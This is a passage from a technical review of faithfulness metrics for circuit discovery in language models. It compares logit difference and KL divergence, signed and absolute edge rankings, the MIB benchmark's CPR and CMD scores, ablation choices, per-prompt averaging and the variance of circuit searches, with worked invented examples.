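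Conmy and colleagues also tried two rules that use the logit difference without simply maximising it. One removes an edge unless doing so widens the gap to the full model's score by at least *τ*. In the invented ledger, the full model scores 3.5 and head E contributes −0.6. If the circuit scores 3.0 when E is tested, removing E raises the score to 3.6 and narrows the gap, so the rule removes E. If the circuit scores 4.5, removing E raises the score to 5.1 and widens the gap by 0.6, so E stays if *τ* is no more than 0.6. The result therefore depends on the order of testing, and they found the rule unstable. In one run of an early version, the logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0.

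The other rule removes an edge only if doing so changes the score by less than *τ* in either direction. It recovered the 2022 circuit even less well than maximising the logit difference did, although it should suit opposing components because it treats a large rise in the score the same as a large fall.

Maximising the task score also led to what Conmy and colleagues call over-optimisation. Some small circuits for the name task reached logit differences above 15, while the full model scored 4.11 on their prompts. They therefore prefer KL divergence, though they describe it only as the least flawed metric they tried.

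### Ranking by sign and ranking by size

Most later methods score every component and keep the highest-ranked ones. A signed ranking orders components by their effect on the logit difference, from most helpful to most opposing. An absolute ranking ignores the sign, so a strong opposing component ranks above a weak helpful one. Methods that use the logit difference can therefore keep opposing components if they rank by absolute value.

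Conmy and colleagues compared how well three search methods recovered the edges of the 2022 circuit, and their results fit this account. Their measure is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect recovery. ACDC and Subnetwork Probing, which trains a mask over the components, are both designed to improve the score of what remains. Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) ranks components by the absolute size of an estimated effect.

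| Method | Recovery with KL divergence | Recovery with logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.869 | 0.589 |
| Subnetwork Probing | 0.823 | 0.707 |
| HISP | 0.789 | 0.836 |

Only HISP did better with the logit difference. The measure covers all 1,041 edges of the circuit, most of which don't involve the negative heads, so it cannot show that the lost sign explains the whole pattern.

"Absolute ranking" can also mean two things. HISP takes the absolute value on each prompt and then averages, while other methods average first and then take the absolute value. A component that adds 1 to the logit difference on half of the prompts and subtracts 1 on the other half scores 1 by the first method and 0 by the second. The order matters for components whose role varies with the prompt, like the MLP neurons that Rushing and Nanda described.

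### Two benchmark scores for two goals

In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two goals: finding the components that make a model good at a task, and finding every component with a measurable effect, whether it helps or not. Many studies mixed the two, for example by searching for both helpful and unhelpful components and then grading the circuit on performance. Mueller and colleagues consider both goals valid, and *MIB* scores each separately.

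Both scores grade a family of circuits of increasing size, which avoids having to choose one cut-off. For each proportion *k* of the model's edges, the method under test supplies a circuit *C_k* with normalised faithfulness *f(C_k)*. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the circuit-model distance (CMD) are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

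A higher CPR is better, and it can exceed 1. The best CMD is 0, and CMD penalizes a circuit as much for scoring above the full model as for scoring below it.

Mueller and colleagues build the circuits for CPR with a signed ranking, since adding the most helpful edges first gives the highest performance. For CMD they use an absolute ranking, because the aim is to match the full model's behaviour, including the effects of opposing edges. They suggest CPR for studying what promotes a behaviour, and CMD for explaining the whole algorithm, including cases where the behaviour is undesirable.

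In the invented ledger, heads A, B, C, D and E contribute +2.0, +1.5, +1.0, −0.9 and −0.6, and "everything else" contributes +0.5. If we treat "everything else" as a sixth component of the same size as each head and assume that the contributions add up, the ledger can show the two scores disagreeing. Each row adds the components in a different order, and we calculate the scores by joining the points with straight lines.

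| Order of adding components | Logit difference after each step | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed: A, B, C, else, E, D | 2.0, 3.5, 4.5, 5.0, 4.4, 3.5 | 1.01 | 0.32 |
| Absolute: A, B, C, D, E, else | 2.0, 3.5, 4.5, 3.6, 3.0, 3.5 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| Opposing heads early: A, D, B, E, C, else | 2.0, 1.1, 2.6, 2.0, 3.0, 3.5 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Balanced by hand: A, B, else, E, C, D | 2.0, 3.5, 4.0, 3.4, 4.4, 3.5 | 0.91 | 0.23 |

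Ranking components by signed score gives a better CPR than ranking them by absolute score, but a worse CMD. Under the signed ranking, the circuit's logit difference rises to 5.0, well above the full model's 3.5, and falls only when the opposing heads are added at the end.

The third row supports an objection to CMD, because a method that correctly identifies D as important and adds it second gets the worst CMD in the table. While a circuit scores below the full model, adding an opposing component moves it further away. The addition improves CMD only once the helping components have raised the circuit's score above the model's. The order in the last row adds the strongest opposing head last, yet its CMD is slightly lower than that of the absolute order (0.226 against 0.231). A low CMD therefore shows that the helping and opposing contributions balance at most circuit sizes, which a method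 can achieve without ranking the opposing components correctly.

CMD is meant to measure behaviour, and a small circuit with A and D does behave less like the model than one with A and B, so the score is defensible. The benchmark also never relies on CMD alone. But the example shows that the score cannot be read as a count of correctly found opposing components.

### What the published scores contain

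Mueller and colleagues estimate both integrals by measuring circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the edges to all of them, and joining the points with straight lines. Because the sizes are unevenly spaced, the circuits with 20 and 50 percent of the edges together get 60 percent of the weight in each score. Those with 1 percent or fewer get about 1.4 percent, so the small circuits that researchers are most likely to interpret hardly affect either score.

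The last of the ten points is the full model, which always has a faithfulness of 1 and accounts for another quarter. A method whose circuits did nothing would therefore get a CPR of about 0.25 and a CMD of about 0.75. Random rankings came close, with CPRs from 0.25 to 0.32 and CMDs from 0.68 to 0.75.

The table gives some scores for the name task in GPT-2 small. Edge activation patching measures each edge's effect directly by swapping in its value from a corrupted prompt. EAP-IG estimates that effect from gradients, which is much faster. Uniform gradient sampling trains a mask to keep the model's predictions unchanged.

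| Method | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| Edge activation patching | 2.30 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 1.85 | 0.03 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Random | 0.25 | 0.75 |

A CPR of 2.30 means that the circuits averaged 230 percent of the full model's score over the range of sizes. The same circuits could not have a CMD of 0.02. For any one family,

$$\text{CMD} \ge |1 - \text{CPR}|$$

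so a CPR of 2.30 implies a CMD of at least 1.30. The two numbers in the first row describe two different families of circuits, built from the same edge scores with and without their signs. Switching from the signed to the absolute ranking is enough to turn circuits that far outperform the model into circuits that match it closely. That is strong evidence that opposing edges matter on this task, although it does not identify them.

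Uniform gradient sampling has a CPR just below 1. Mueller and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the method's training preserves the model's behaviour and does not favour edges that help with the task.

The size of the overshoot depends on the task as well as the method. With EAP-IG on Llama 3.1 8B, the CPR was 2.08 for the name task and 0.99 for arithmetic. Either opposing edges have little net effect on the arithmetic prompts, or the estimated signs were too inaccurate to separate them from helping edges, and we can't tell which from the scores.

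The benchmark's leaderboard passes each CPR score through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, before averaging. This keeps one very high score from dominating the average, but a circuit family that overshoots still scores higher than one that matches the model exactly. A CPR of 2.30 becomes 0.91, while an exact match gets 0.73.

### Edges whose sign changes with the sample

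Both rankings assume that an edge has a stable effect to rank. Edge attribution patching, the method on which EAP-IG builds, estimates the effect of the edge from component *u* to component *v* as

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (a_u - a'_u)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v}$$

where *a_u* and *a′_u* are the outputs of *u* on the clean and corrupted prompts, and the gradient gives the change in the metric *m* per unit change in the input to *v*. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. A positive score means that the edge's clean value helps the task, compared with its corrupted value, and a negative score means that it opposes it. Both factors vary with the prompt, so the sign can too.

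*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how three teams tried to improve on the benchmark's methods. In one entry, *Improving Circuit Faithfulness via Better Edge Selection* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025), the team observed that some edges score positive on one sample of prompts and negative on another from the same task. They therefore recomputed the scores on many random resamples of the training prompts and discarded edges whose sign was inconsistent.

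Their second change combines the two rankings by filling a fixed share of the circuit with the most positive edges and choosing the rest by absolute size. With a half-and-half split, a four-component circuit from the ledger would take A and B first, then C and D. The fixed share limits how many opposing edges can enter, which neither ranking does alone. The team also replaced the usual method of picking edges one by one with an optimisation over the whole selection.

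*Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Circuit Localization Methods* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines several sets of edge scores. Its hybrid version averages three gradient-based estimates with the results of a trained pruning mask. It has no special rule for opposing edges, though averaging should shrink an edge's score when the methods disagree about its sign. A third entry, by Brunello and colleagues, scores whole paths from input to output instead of single edges.

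Arad and colleagues label their results as from the benchmark's private test set, but their baseline rows repeat the figures Mueller and colleagues gave for the public set. The table below instead compares the entries with the private-set baselines from *MIB*, again for the name task.

| Method | GPT-2 small: CPR | GPT-2 small: CMD | Qwen-2.5 0.5B: CPR | Qwen-2.5 0.5B: CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
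| Edge activation patching (baseline) | 2.39 | 0.01 | 1.20 | 0.48 |
| EAP-IG, inputs (baseline) | 1.89 | 0.03 | 1.73 | 0.02 |
| Sign filtering and mixed ranking | 1.89 | 0.02 | 1.71 | 0.01 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 0.03 | 1.88 | 0.02 |
| Path scoring | 2.24 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.57 |

The sign-based entry improved CMD by 0.01 on each model and barely changed CPR. The hybrid ensemble had a clearly higher CPR than EAP-IG and the same CMD. On Llama 3.1 8B, however, the sign-based entry raised CPR for the name task from 2.04 to 2.39, but its CMD on multiple-choice questions was 0.45, much worse than the 0.14 for EAP-IG. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is clearly best and that the best choice depends on the metric.

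They suggest that discarding inconsistent edges and mixing the two rankings may act as regularisation, removing components whose effects are strong but erratic. The filter could also remove real opposing effects. An edge may oppose the task on some prompts and help on others because the component responds to the text, as copy suppression does. Resampling cannot distinguish such an edge from one whose average is close to zero because of noise. Checking the edge's sign separately on different kinds of prompt would distinguish the two cases.

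## How far a score moves when the method changes slightly

In 2022, Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovered 87 percent of GPT-2 small's logit difference on the name task. In 2024, Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit with alternative methods, any of which a careful researcher could have chosen. Some of these methods gave scores above 100 percent, and some gave scores below 0.

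### Six choices behind one percentage

Miller and colleagues describe every such test by six choices.

| Choice | Options | Wang and colleagues' test in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, or sparse features | Heads |
| Component type | Nodes, edges or branches | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zeros, noise, a mean, or the output on another prompt | Mean over prompts with unrelated names |
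| Token positions | Every position, or only those that the circuit specifies | Those that the circuit specifies |
| Direction | Remove clean information from a clean run, or restore it in a corrupted run | Remove |
| Set | The circuit or its complement | The complement |

Node ablation changes a component's output for every later component that receives it, while edge ablation changes it for only one of them. A branch is a complete route from input to output. The number of branches grows exponentially with the number of layers, so Miller and colleagues left them out of their experiments.

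The result expected of a good circuit depends on whether the test ablates components or restores them, and on which components it changes. In a clean run, ablating the circuit should destroy performance, but ablating the rest of the model should not. In a corrupted run, restoring the circuit's clean values should recover performance, but restoring those of the rest of the model should not.

Ablating the complement in a clean run and restoring the circuit in a corrupted run both test whether the circuit is enough for the task, but they treat omitted opposing heads differently. Heads in an ablated complement can't respond to anything, whereas restoring the circuit's values in a corrupted run lets clean information pass from the circuit through the rest of the model. If the corrupted prompt also contains "Mary", a restored name mover could trigger a copy-suppressing head outside the circuit,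 which would lower the score. A circuit without the negative name mover heads should therefore overshoot less in the restoration test. This follows from how the two tests work, but none of the studies discussed here measured it.

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same combination of choices. The output metric is a choice in addition to the six.

### The name circuit under other tests

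Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions but tested it by ablating nodes. In 2024, Miller and colleagues tried ablating both nodes and edges, and changed several other details.

| Change to the test | Effect on the recovered logit difference |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher |
| Use the output on another prompt instead of a mean | Lower (p = 0.00001 for nodes, not significant for edges) |
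| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Use only prompts where the repeated name comes first ("When John and Mary ... John gave") | Higher than with the other order |
| Average over more prompts to get the mean | Higher with each increase |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

The test with edges and specified positions comes closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed, and its median score was well above 100 percent. A few extreme prompts can't explain a median that high. Miller and colleagues call the result concerning, and suggest that researchers who had seen it in 2022 might have trusted the circuit less or included different edges.

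They don't explain the overshoot, but copy suppression may explain it, because the negative heads suppress "Mary" mainly in response to the name movers' signal. That signal reaches the negative heads in a node-level test whenever both groups are in the circuit, but in an edge-level test it reaches them only if the circuit also includes the edges that carry it.

In the invented ledger, the circuit with all five heads scores 3.0 when researchers ablate nodes, or 86 percent of the full model's 3.5. Now suppose they ablate edges instead. The circuit leaves out the edges from the helping heads to opposing heads D and E, and the test replaces the values on those edges with values from prompts about other people. D and E then no longer receive a prediction to suppress. If their combined contribution goes from −1.5 to zero, the circuit scores 4.5, or 129 percent, even though it still contains both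 heads. A list of the heads in a circuit is therefore not enough to show whether the circuit includes the effect of the opposing ones.

The lower score from ignoring token positions may also partly reflect outputs that work against the task. A test that ignores positions keeps the outputs of a circuit's heads at every position, including those where the heads have no role in the circuit. If keeping these extra outputs lowers the score, they must work against the right name on balance.

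Resample ablation is like mean ablation with an average over a single prompt, so it makes sense that it scores lowest and that the score rises as the average covers more prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged over about seven prompts per template, so their average still contains a noticeable trace of each prompt's names, which is false information about the prompt under test. Miller and colleagues used 100 prompts in their main comparison, so even their version of the original test is not an exact repeat.

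Moving from nodes to edges can lower a score. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared an edge-level test with a source-level one, which keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. In the paper's copying task, the model sees a series of unrelated words, then the first five again, and has to produce the word that came next. The circuit was a core of edges that the search had selected for all five sets of words. In five Pythia models, its accuracy was 0.12 to 0.62 at edge level and 0.51 to 0.99 at source level. The gap was 0.22 in the smallest model and 0.85 in the largest.

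Removing the extra connections lowered the score on the copying task, where they mostly helped, but raised it on the name task. Part of the difference may come from the metric, since accuracy can't exceed 100 percent and the logit difference has no upper limit. The core is also deliberately incomplete. In the largest model, the full circuits had an edge-level accuracy of 0.88, so the 0.85 gap is not typical of a finished circuit. Still, a reader can't predict whether a score is too high or too low just from knowing that the test kept extra connections.

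### The docstring circuit

Miller and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2024 on a circuit that Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak had found in 2023. The circuit is in a model with four layers of attention heads and no MLPs. The model is given the start of a Python function, followed by documentation describing some of its parameters, and has to predict the next parameter. If the function lists "file, run, client, project" and the documentation has covered "file" and "run", the answer is "client".

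Heimersheim and Janiak tested nodes with resample ablation at all positions and counted how often the right answer had the highest logit. Miller and colleagues found that testing edges with resample ablation would have made the circuit look significantly worse, while testing edges with mean ablation could have made it look better. For this circuit, the effect of testing edges instead of nodes depends on the replacement value, so readers can't correct for either choice by subtracting a fixed amount.

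Token positions also affected the docstring circuit's scores, but in the opposite direction to the name task. Restricting the circuit to its specified positions gave low scores at both node and edge level. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit's components contribute significantly at positions that Heimersheim and Janiak had left out. The original test could not have revealed this gap in the circuit's description because it did not take positions into account.

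### Averaging before or after dividing

Researchers can turn the same measurements into a percentage in two ways. Write $m_x$ for the full model's logit difference on prompt $x$, $c_x$ for the circuit's, and $n$ for the number of prompts. The two formulas are

$$\text{ratio of means} = \frac{\sum_x c_x}{\sum_x m_x} \qquad\qquad \text{mean of ratios} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \frac{c_x}{m_x}$$

Wang and colleagues used the ratio of means. An invented example with two prompts shows how far apart the results can be.

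| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Absolute gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 80% |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 900% |
| Average | 2.05 | 2.05 | 0.8 | 490% |

The ratio of means is 2.05/2.05, or 100 percent, and the mean of ratios is 490 percent. Neither number describes the circuit well. The circuit's score is 0.8 below the model's on one prompt and 0.8 above it on the other. These errors cancel in the ratio of means, and the mean of ratios is large because the second prompt's denominator is tiny.

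The ratio of means is itself an average of the per-prompt ratios, in which each prompt counts in proportion to the full model's score:

$$\frac{\sum_x c_x}{\sum_x m_x} = \sum_x w_x\,\frac{c_x}{m_x}, \qquad w_x = \frac{m_x}{\sum_y m_y}$$

In the example, the ratio of means gives the first prompt almost 98 percent of the weight. This keeps the ratio stable, but prompts on which the model has only a slight preference hardly count. The mean of ratios gives every prompt the same weight and can change sign. If the model had scored −0.1 on the second prompt and the circuit 0.7, the gap between them would still be 0.8. The ratio for that prompt would be −700 percent and the mean of ratios −310 percent, while the ratio of means would stay at 100 percent. On the name task, GPT-2 small's logit difference was not positive on about 0.7 percent of prompts when measured in 2022.

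Scores on real prompts vary almost as much. On the name circuit, Miller and colleagues found in 2024 that the interquartile range of per-prompt scores (the spread of the middle half) reached 50 percentage points. Several prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Such scores don't require the circuit to do anything extreme, since a circuit with a logit difference of 3.0 would score 20,000 percent on a prompt where the full model's logit difference is 0.015.

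The interquartile range is harder to dismiss than the outliers because half of the prompts lie at or beyond its two ends. A width of 50 points therefore means that the circuit often misses the model's score by a lot. Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit should have a low spread as well as a good average. Otherwise, a search for the best average can select a circuit whose high and low scores happen to balance.

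### Prompts with a weak signal

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, examined what causes the most extreme scores. They measured each prompt's error as the distance between its normalised score and 1. Researchers usually find a circuit by averaging over many prompts, so Wu and colleagues tested whether errors vary because the circuit suits some prompts better than others. They searched for a separate circuit for each prompt, always with about the same number of edges, and the errors still varied greatly. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the model must choose between a singular and a plural verb, one prompt had an error of 20 while most others with the same wording had low errors.

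The error on that prompt also did not shrink steadily as the circuit grew. It was 0.267 with 31 edges but about 80 at a larger size. To reduce this noise, Wu and colleagues assigned each circuit the worst error at its own size or any larger one. They then compared the errors with the denominator, which is the change in the model's output between the corrupted and clean prompts.

The largest errors usually came from prompts with a denominator near zero, even though the absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. Dividing by a small number therefore made modest gaps look like severe failures. Both trends appeared across three tasks, including the name task, in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

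Wu and colleagues call this variation "largely benign", but by their explanation the metric is only part of the cause. When the model's preference is stronger, most of the increase comes from the edges that matter most, while minor edges contribute about as much as before. They call this selective contribution scaling. As a made-up example, suppose the main edges contribute 9 and the minor ones 1 on a clear prompt, but 1 and 0.8 on a weak one. A circuit containing only the main edges misses 10 percent of the total on the clear prompt and 44 percent on the weak one, although the absolute gap falls from 1 to 0.8. The omitted edges account for a larger share of the model's preference on the weak prompt.

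The analysis also leaves two of the 2024 findings unexplained. It accounts for extreme ratios on individual prompts, but not for a median above 100 percent, which means that the circuit overshoots on at least half of the prompts. It also doesn't explain why the absolute gap grows with the signal, so that the circuits' error, in logits or probability, is largest on the prompts where the model favors one answer most strongly.

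### A clipped score for single prompts

Small denominators are a bigger problem when researchers want to explain one answer at a time. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, looked for circuits behind individual answers to MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. They used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 386,713 edges in their analysis. The normalised score often went above 1 or below 0 and jumped about as they added edges. They proposed a clipped alternative, which they derived from the benchmark score CMD:

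$$\text{clipped score} = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{m(M) - m(C)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}\right|,\ 1\right)$$

Here $m(M)$, $m(C)$ and $m(\varnothing)$ are the metric values for the full model, the circuit, and the full model on the corrupted prompt. The score is 1 when the circuit and model agree, and 0 when the gap between them is at least as large as the denominator. The table gives three marketing questions from the paper, for which the metric is the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones.

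| Question | Edges in circuit | Full model | Corrupted prompt | Circuit | Normalised score | Clipped score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 250,000 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 5,000 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

On question 2, the circuit has a normalised score of 132 percent, although it scores 0.09 and the full model scores 0.17. The normalised score exceeds 1 because the model happened to do better on the corrupted prompt, which makes the denominator negative. A reader who saw only "132 percent" would conclude that the circuit had outperformed the model, and might look for omitted opposing components even though they did not cause the high score.

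Clipping stops any single prompt from dominating an average. In the two-prompt example above, with corrupted scores of zero, the clipped scores are 80 percent and 0, so their mean is 40 percent instead of 490 percent. But a clipped score still depends on the denominator. A gap of 0.14 gives a clipped score of 0 on question 1, where the denominator is 0.12, but would give about 0.67 on question 3, where the denominator is 0.43.

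Clipping also hides whether a circuit scored above or below the model. A circuit at 129 percent of the model's score and one at 71 percent both get 0.71, although the first is probably missing some components that work against the task and the second is missing some that help. Any circuit above 200 percent gets 0, the same as a circuit that does nothing. The clipped score is useful for comparing how closely circuits match a model, but anyone studying opposing components also needs the unclipped scores.

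### Worst cases

An average score can also look acceptable while the circuit fails on a recognisable group of prompts. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the prompts on which circuits differ most from the full model. They tested the name and docstring circuits, and one for the task of giving a war an end year later than its start year. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, resample-ablated everything outside the circuit for all million pairs, and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the circuit's.

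| Circuit | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Highest found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Years | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The name circuit did worst, and many of its worst prompts involved a romantic object, "kiss" or "necklace". Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit may become active only in such contexts. Their prompts had just eight possible objects, so other objects could cause other failures. For the docstring circuit, seven of the ten worst pairs shared one corrupted prompt, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the word did not appear in the clean prompt.

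The year circuit's worst cases were less surprising. They came from clean prompts with a late year, such as 94, which leaves few valid answers, and corrupted prompts ending in 01, which makes almost every answer valid. Even in the ten worst cases, the circuit and the model had the same top prediction.

These results need careful interpretation because the original studies matched their prompts more closely. In the matched pairs for the name task, only the names differed, but uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso mixed the pairs freely, so the complement could carry information about a different object and place. The circuit is meant to choose between names, not to track the object, so part of the divergence may measure the effect of false information about the rest of the sentence. They argue that the broader test is better, and it is more relevant to anyone who wants a circuit to explain all of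 the model's predictions.

Because the divergence has no sign, the romantic prompts also don't show whether the missing components help or oppose.

The highest value found in a worst-case test that uses sampling is only a lower limit on the true maximum. Percentiles are easier to bound, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,049 independent samples are enough for the sample's 99.5th percentile to be at least as high as the true 99th percentile, with 95 percent confidence. Their million pairs are not independent, because each prompt appears in 1,000 of them, so they treat the data as equivalent to at least 1,000 independent samples.

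### When the search finds a different circuit

These results all concern the score of a fixed circuit. The search that produces the circuit adds uncertainty too, because a second search on slightly different data may return different edges. A circuit's score can be stable across tests even if a new search would not find that circuit again, and the reverse is also possible.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the search varies. They first measured each edge's effect separately for each prompt in the name task, using GPT-2 small. When they computed the effects exactly, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. When they used edge attribution patching, which estimates the effects quickly from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

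Variation of this size can change the sign of an edge's score. If an edge's scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of half the mean, about 2 percent of prompts would give a score of the opposite sign to the mean. If the standard deviation equalled the mean, about 16 percent would. Fast estimates could therefore make an edge that helps the task appear to work against it on a fair number of prompts, or the reverse.

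An average can be reliable even when scores vary widely across prompts. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 10 percent of the mean, which is precise enough to identify the strongest edges. Problems are more likely with the many weaker edges near the cut-off, where a small change in the average determines which ones are included.

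Méloux and colleagues then repeated whole searches with changed data and compared the resulting circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. They also measured circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model give different answers. The averages below cover GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B.

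| Change to the data | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Draw the same prompts again with replacement | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Use new datasets of the same kind | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrase the prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The rows are not fully comparable because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts. Circuits for that task had high errors in at least one model, so leaving the task out probably lowers the error in the last row.

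Changing the search settings had larger effects. On the name task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, the median circuit had 6 edges and one variant had 9, and they shared only one edge, an overlap of 0.071. But the variant also gave a different answer from the model on 69 percent of prompts, as did most of the other variants. These very small circuits reproduced the model badly, so their disagreement is weaker evidence about searches that find faithful circuits.

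Wu and colleagues think better estimates can remove some of this variation. EAP-IG gives the gradient the same weight at every step between the corrupted and clean prompts, while their method, CEAP, weights it by how much the edge's value changed during that step. On four samples of 1,000 prompts per task, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, and reproduced the model about as well.

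The effect of rewording the prompts is harder to correct for. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each subject-verb agreement prompt, and the circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template. Circuits shared many edges within a group but almost none across groups. They infer that the model uses different circuits for different wordings, and that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible because nobody can list every wording.

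### Different edges with the same function

Low edge overlap doesn't prove that two circuits work differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this with 75 circuits from five Pythia models, keeping the task the same but using words from different frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common. Each band had three independent samples, as did a mixed control. Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, by 0.013 to 0.032 on the Jaccard index, so anyone comparing only the edges could conclude that the models process rare and common words differently.

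The study then tried each circuit on the other bands. Edges that the search had selected for only one band improved accuracy on the other bands 81 to 97 percent as much as on their own. The study also repeated the search for each band. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21 to 27 percent of the edges appeared in all three circuits for a band. Yet across the five models, a circuit did almost exactly as well on another sample from its band as on its own, with ratios of 0.990 to 1.017.

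A control experiment supports the interpretation. The researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules and confirmed by direct ablation that six of the models used different components for each rule. In these six, the same methods detected a difference in both edges and function, so they can find separate mechanisms. However, the main comparison relied on accuracy. Two circuits can both choose the right word but differ in how strongly they prefer it, and a missing opposing component would show up in that difference.

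This evidence weakens the case that each wording has its own mechanism, because that case rests mainly on edge overlap. Wu and colleagues do give one example of a circuit behaving differently on another prompt, where patching a circuit that should have encouraged plural verbs made the model favour singular ones. But on the name task, Wu and Barez found that small circuits EAP-IG had found from paraphrases worked on the original prompt, even though EAP-IG failed to find a faithful circuit from that prompt itself. Testing each circuit on the other wordings would show how often each outcome occurs.

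### When a new score answers a new question

One reply is that different tests should give different results. Miller and colleagues make part of this argument themselves, using the compiled X-Proportion model, whose correct circuit depends on the ablation. If two researchers are measuring different things, a disagreement between their scores is no cause for alarm.

The reply is right about several of the six choices, where different options test different things. Ablating the circuit tests a different property from ablating its complement. Node ablation tests a set of components, while edge ablation tests a claim about how they connect. A test that distinguishes token positions checks the positions at which the components act. The replacement value determines which information the circuit has to supply.

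If the claim determines the right test, the name circuit's original score of 87 percent is still not justified. A circuit defined by edges and positions needs a test with edges and positions, as Miller and colleagues recommend, and that test gave a median well above 100 percent. The 87 percent applies only to the looser question of which heads to include.

Other changes to the method don't change what the score is meant to measure. Averaging over more prompts only gives a better estimate of the same quantity, so a score that is still rising as prompts are added is not yet reliable. Drawing a new sample of prompts from the same source, or switching to another approximation of an edge's effect, doesn't change the task either. The two averaging formulas do weight prompts differently, and a researcher could have a reason to weight every prompt equally. But a circuit's score shouldn't depend mainly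 on the prompts where the model has almost no preference.

The 2022 circuit was meant to cover both name orders, so a gap between their scores is evidence about the circuit and a reason to report the scores separately. The same applies to romantic objects and new sentence templates if the original claim covered them. If the claim covered only 15 templates, a failure on another template limits how far it generalizes but doesn't refute it.

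### Reporting a score that others can check

Miller and colleagues ask researchers to describe their procedure precisely and to evaluate both average and worst cases. For a fixed circuit, the description should cover all six choices, as well as the metric, the averaging formula and the number of prompts in any mean. With the raw scores of the circuit, the full model and the empty circuit, readers can calculate other ratios and see the direction of any error. A median and quartiles show the spread across prompts, and absolute gaps show whether extreme percentages come from small denominators.

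Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the search on resampled data and reporting the average overlap between the circuits found and the variation in circuit error. They also want researchers to justify their settings and disclose when a circuit appears only under some settings. "Many Circuits, One Mechanism" recommends keeping the edges that appear in most repeated searches and testing circuits on each other's data before concluding that they are different mechanisms.

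Software is starting to make such reports easier. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a library that runs several checks on each circuit instead of returning a single faithfulness score. Its shared format also lets researchers run the same checks on circuits from different search methods.

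Any such toolkit would be better if it marked a ratio as invalid when the denominator is close to zero or has the wrong sign, and printed the raw scores instead. The cut-off should depend on measurement noise. For example, if random circuits of the same size differ by 0.2 logits, a denominator of 0.1 is too small to give a meaningful percentage. The toolkit should also report how many prompts it excluded, because the model's preference is weakest on those prompts and a circuit may describe them worst.

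## Whether a better score means a better circuit

Researchers also use faithfulness to choose between circuits. A search program keeps the candidates with the best scores, and a researcher who has several circuits will usually report the most faithful one. This works only if the score ranks circuits correctly, and a score can be stable for each circuit but still rank them wrongly.

### Selection by cancellation

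A search that is free to remove many components can remove some that help with the task and some that work against it, so that the effects on the score cancel out. The remaining circuit then matches the full model's score but computes the answer differently.

In an invented example, a model has to continue "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with the pronoun that fits the first name, here "him". The two names have opposite genders in every prompt the search uses. Component P promotes the pronoun that fits the first name, Q promotes the pronoun that does not fit the second name, and R cancels Q's output.

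| | Opposite genders (used in the search) | Same gender |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of P | +3 | +3 |
| Contribution of Q | +3 | −3 |
| Contribution of R | −3 | +3 |
| Full model | 3 | 3 |
| Circuit with only P | 3 | 3 |
| Circuit with only Q | 3 | −3 |

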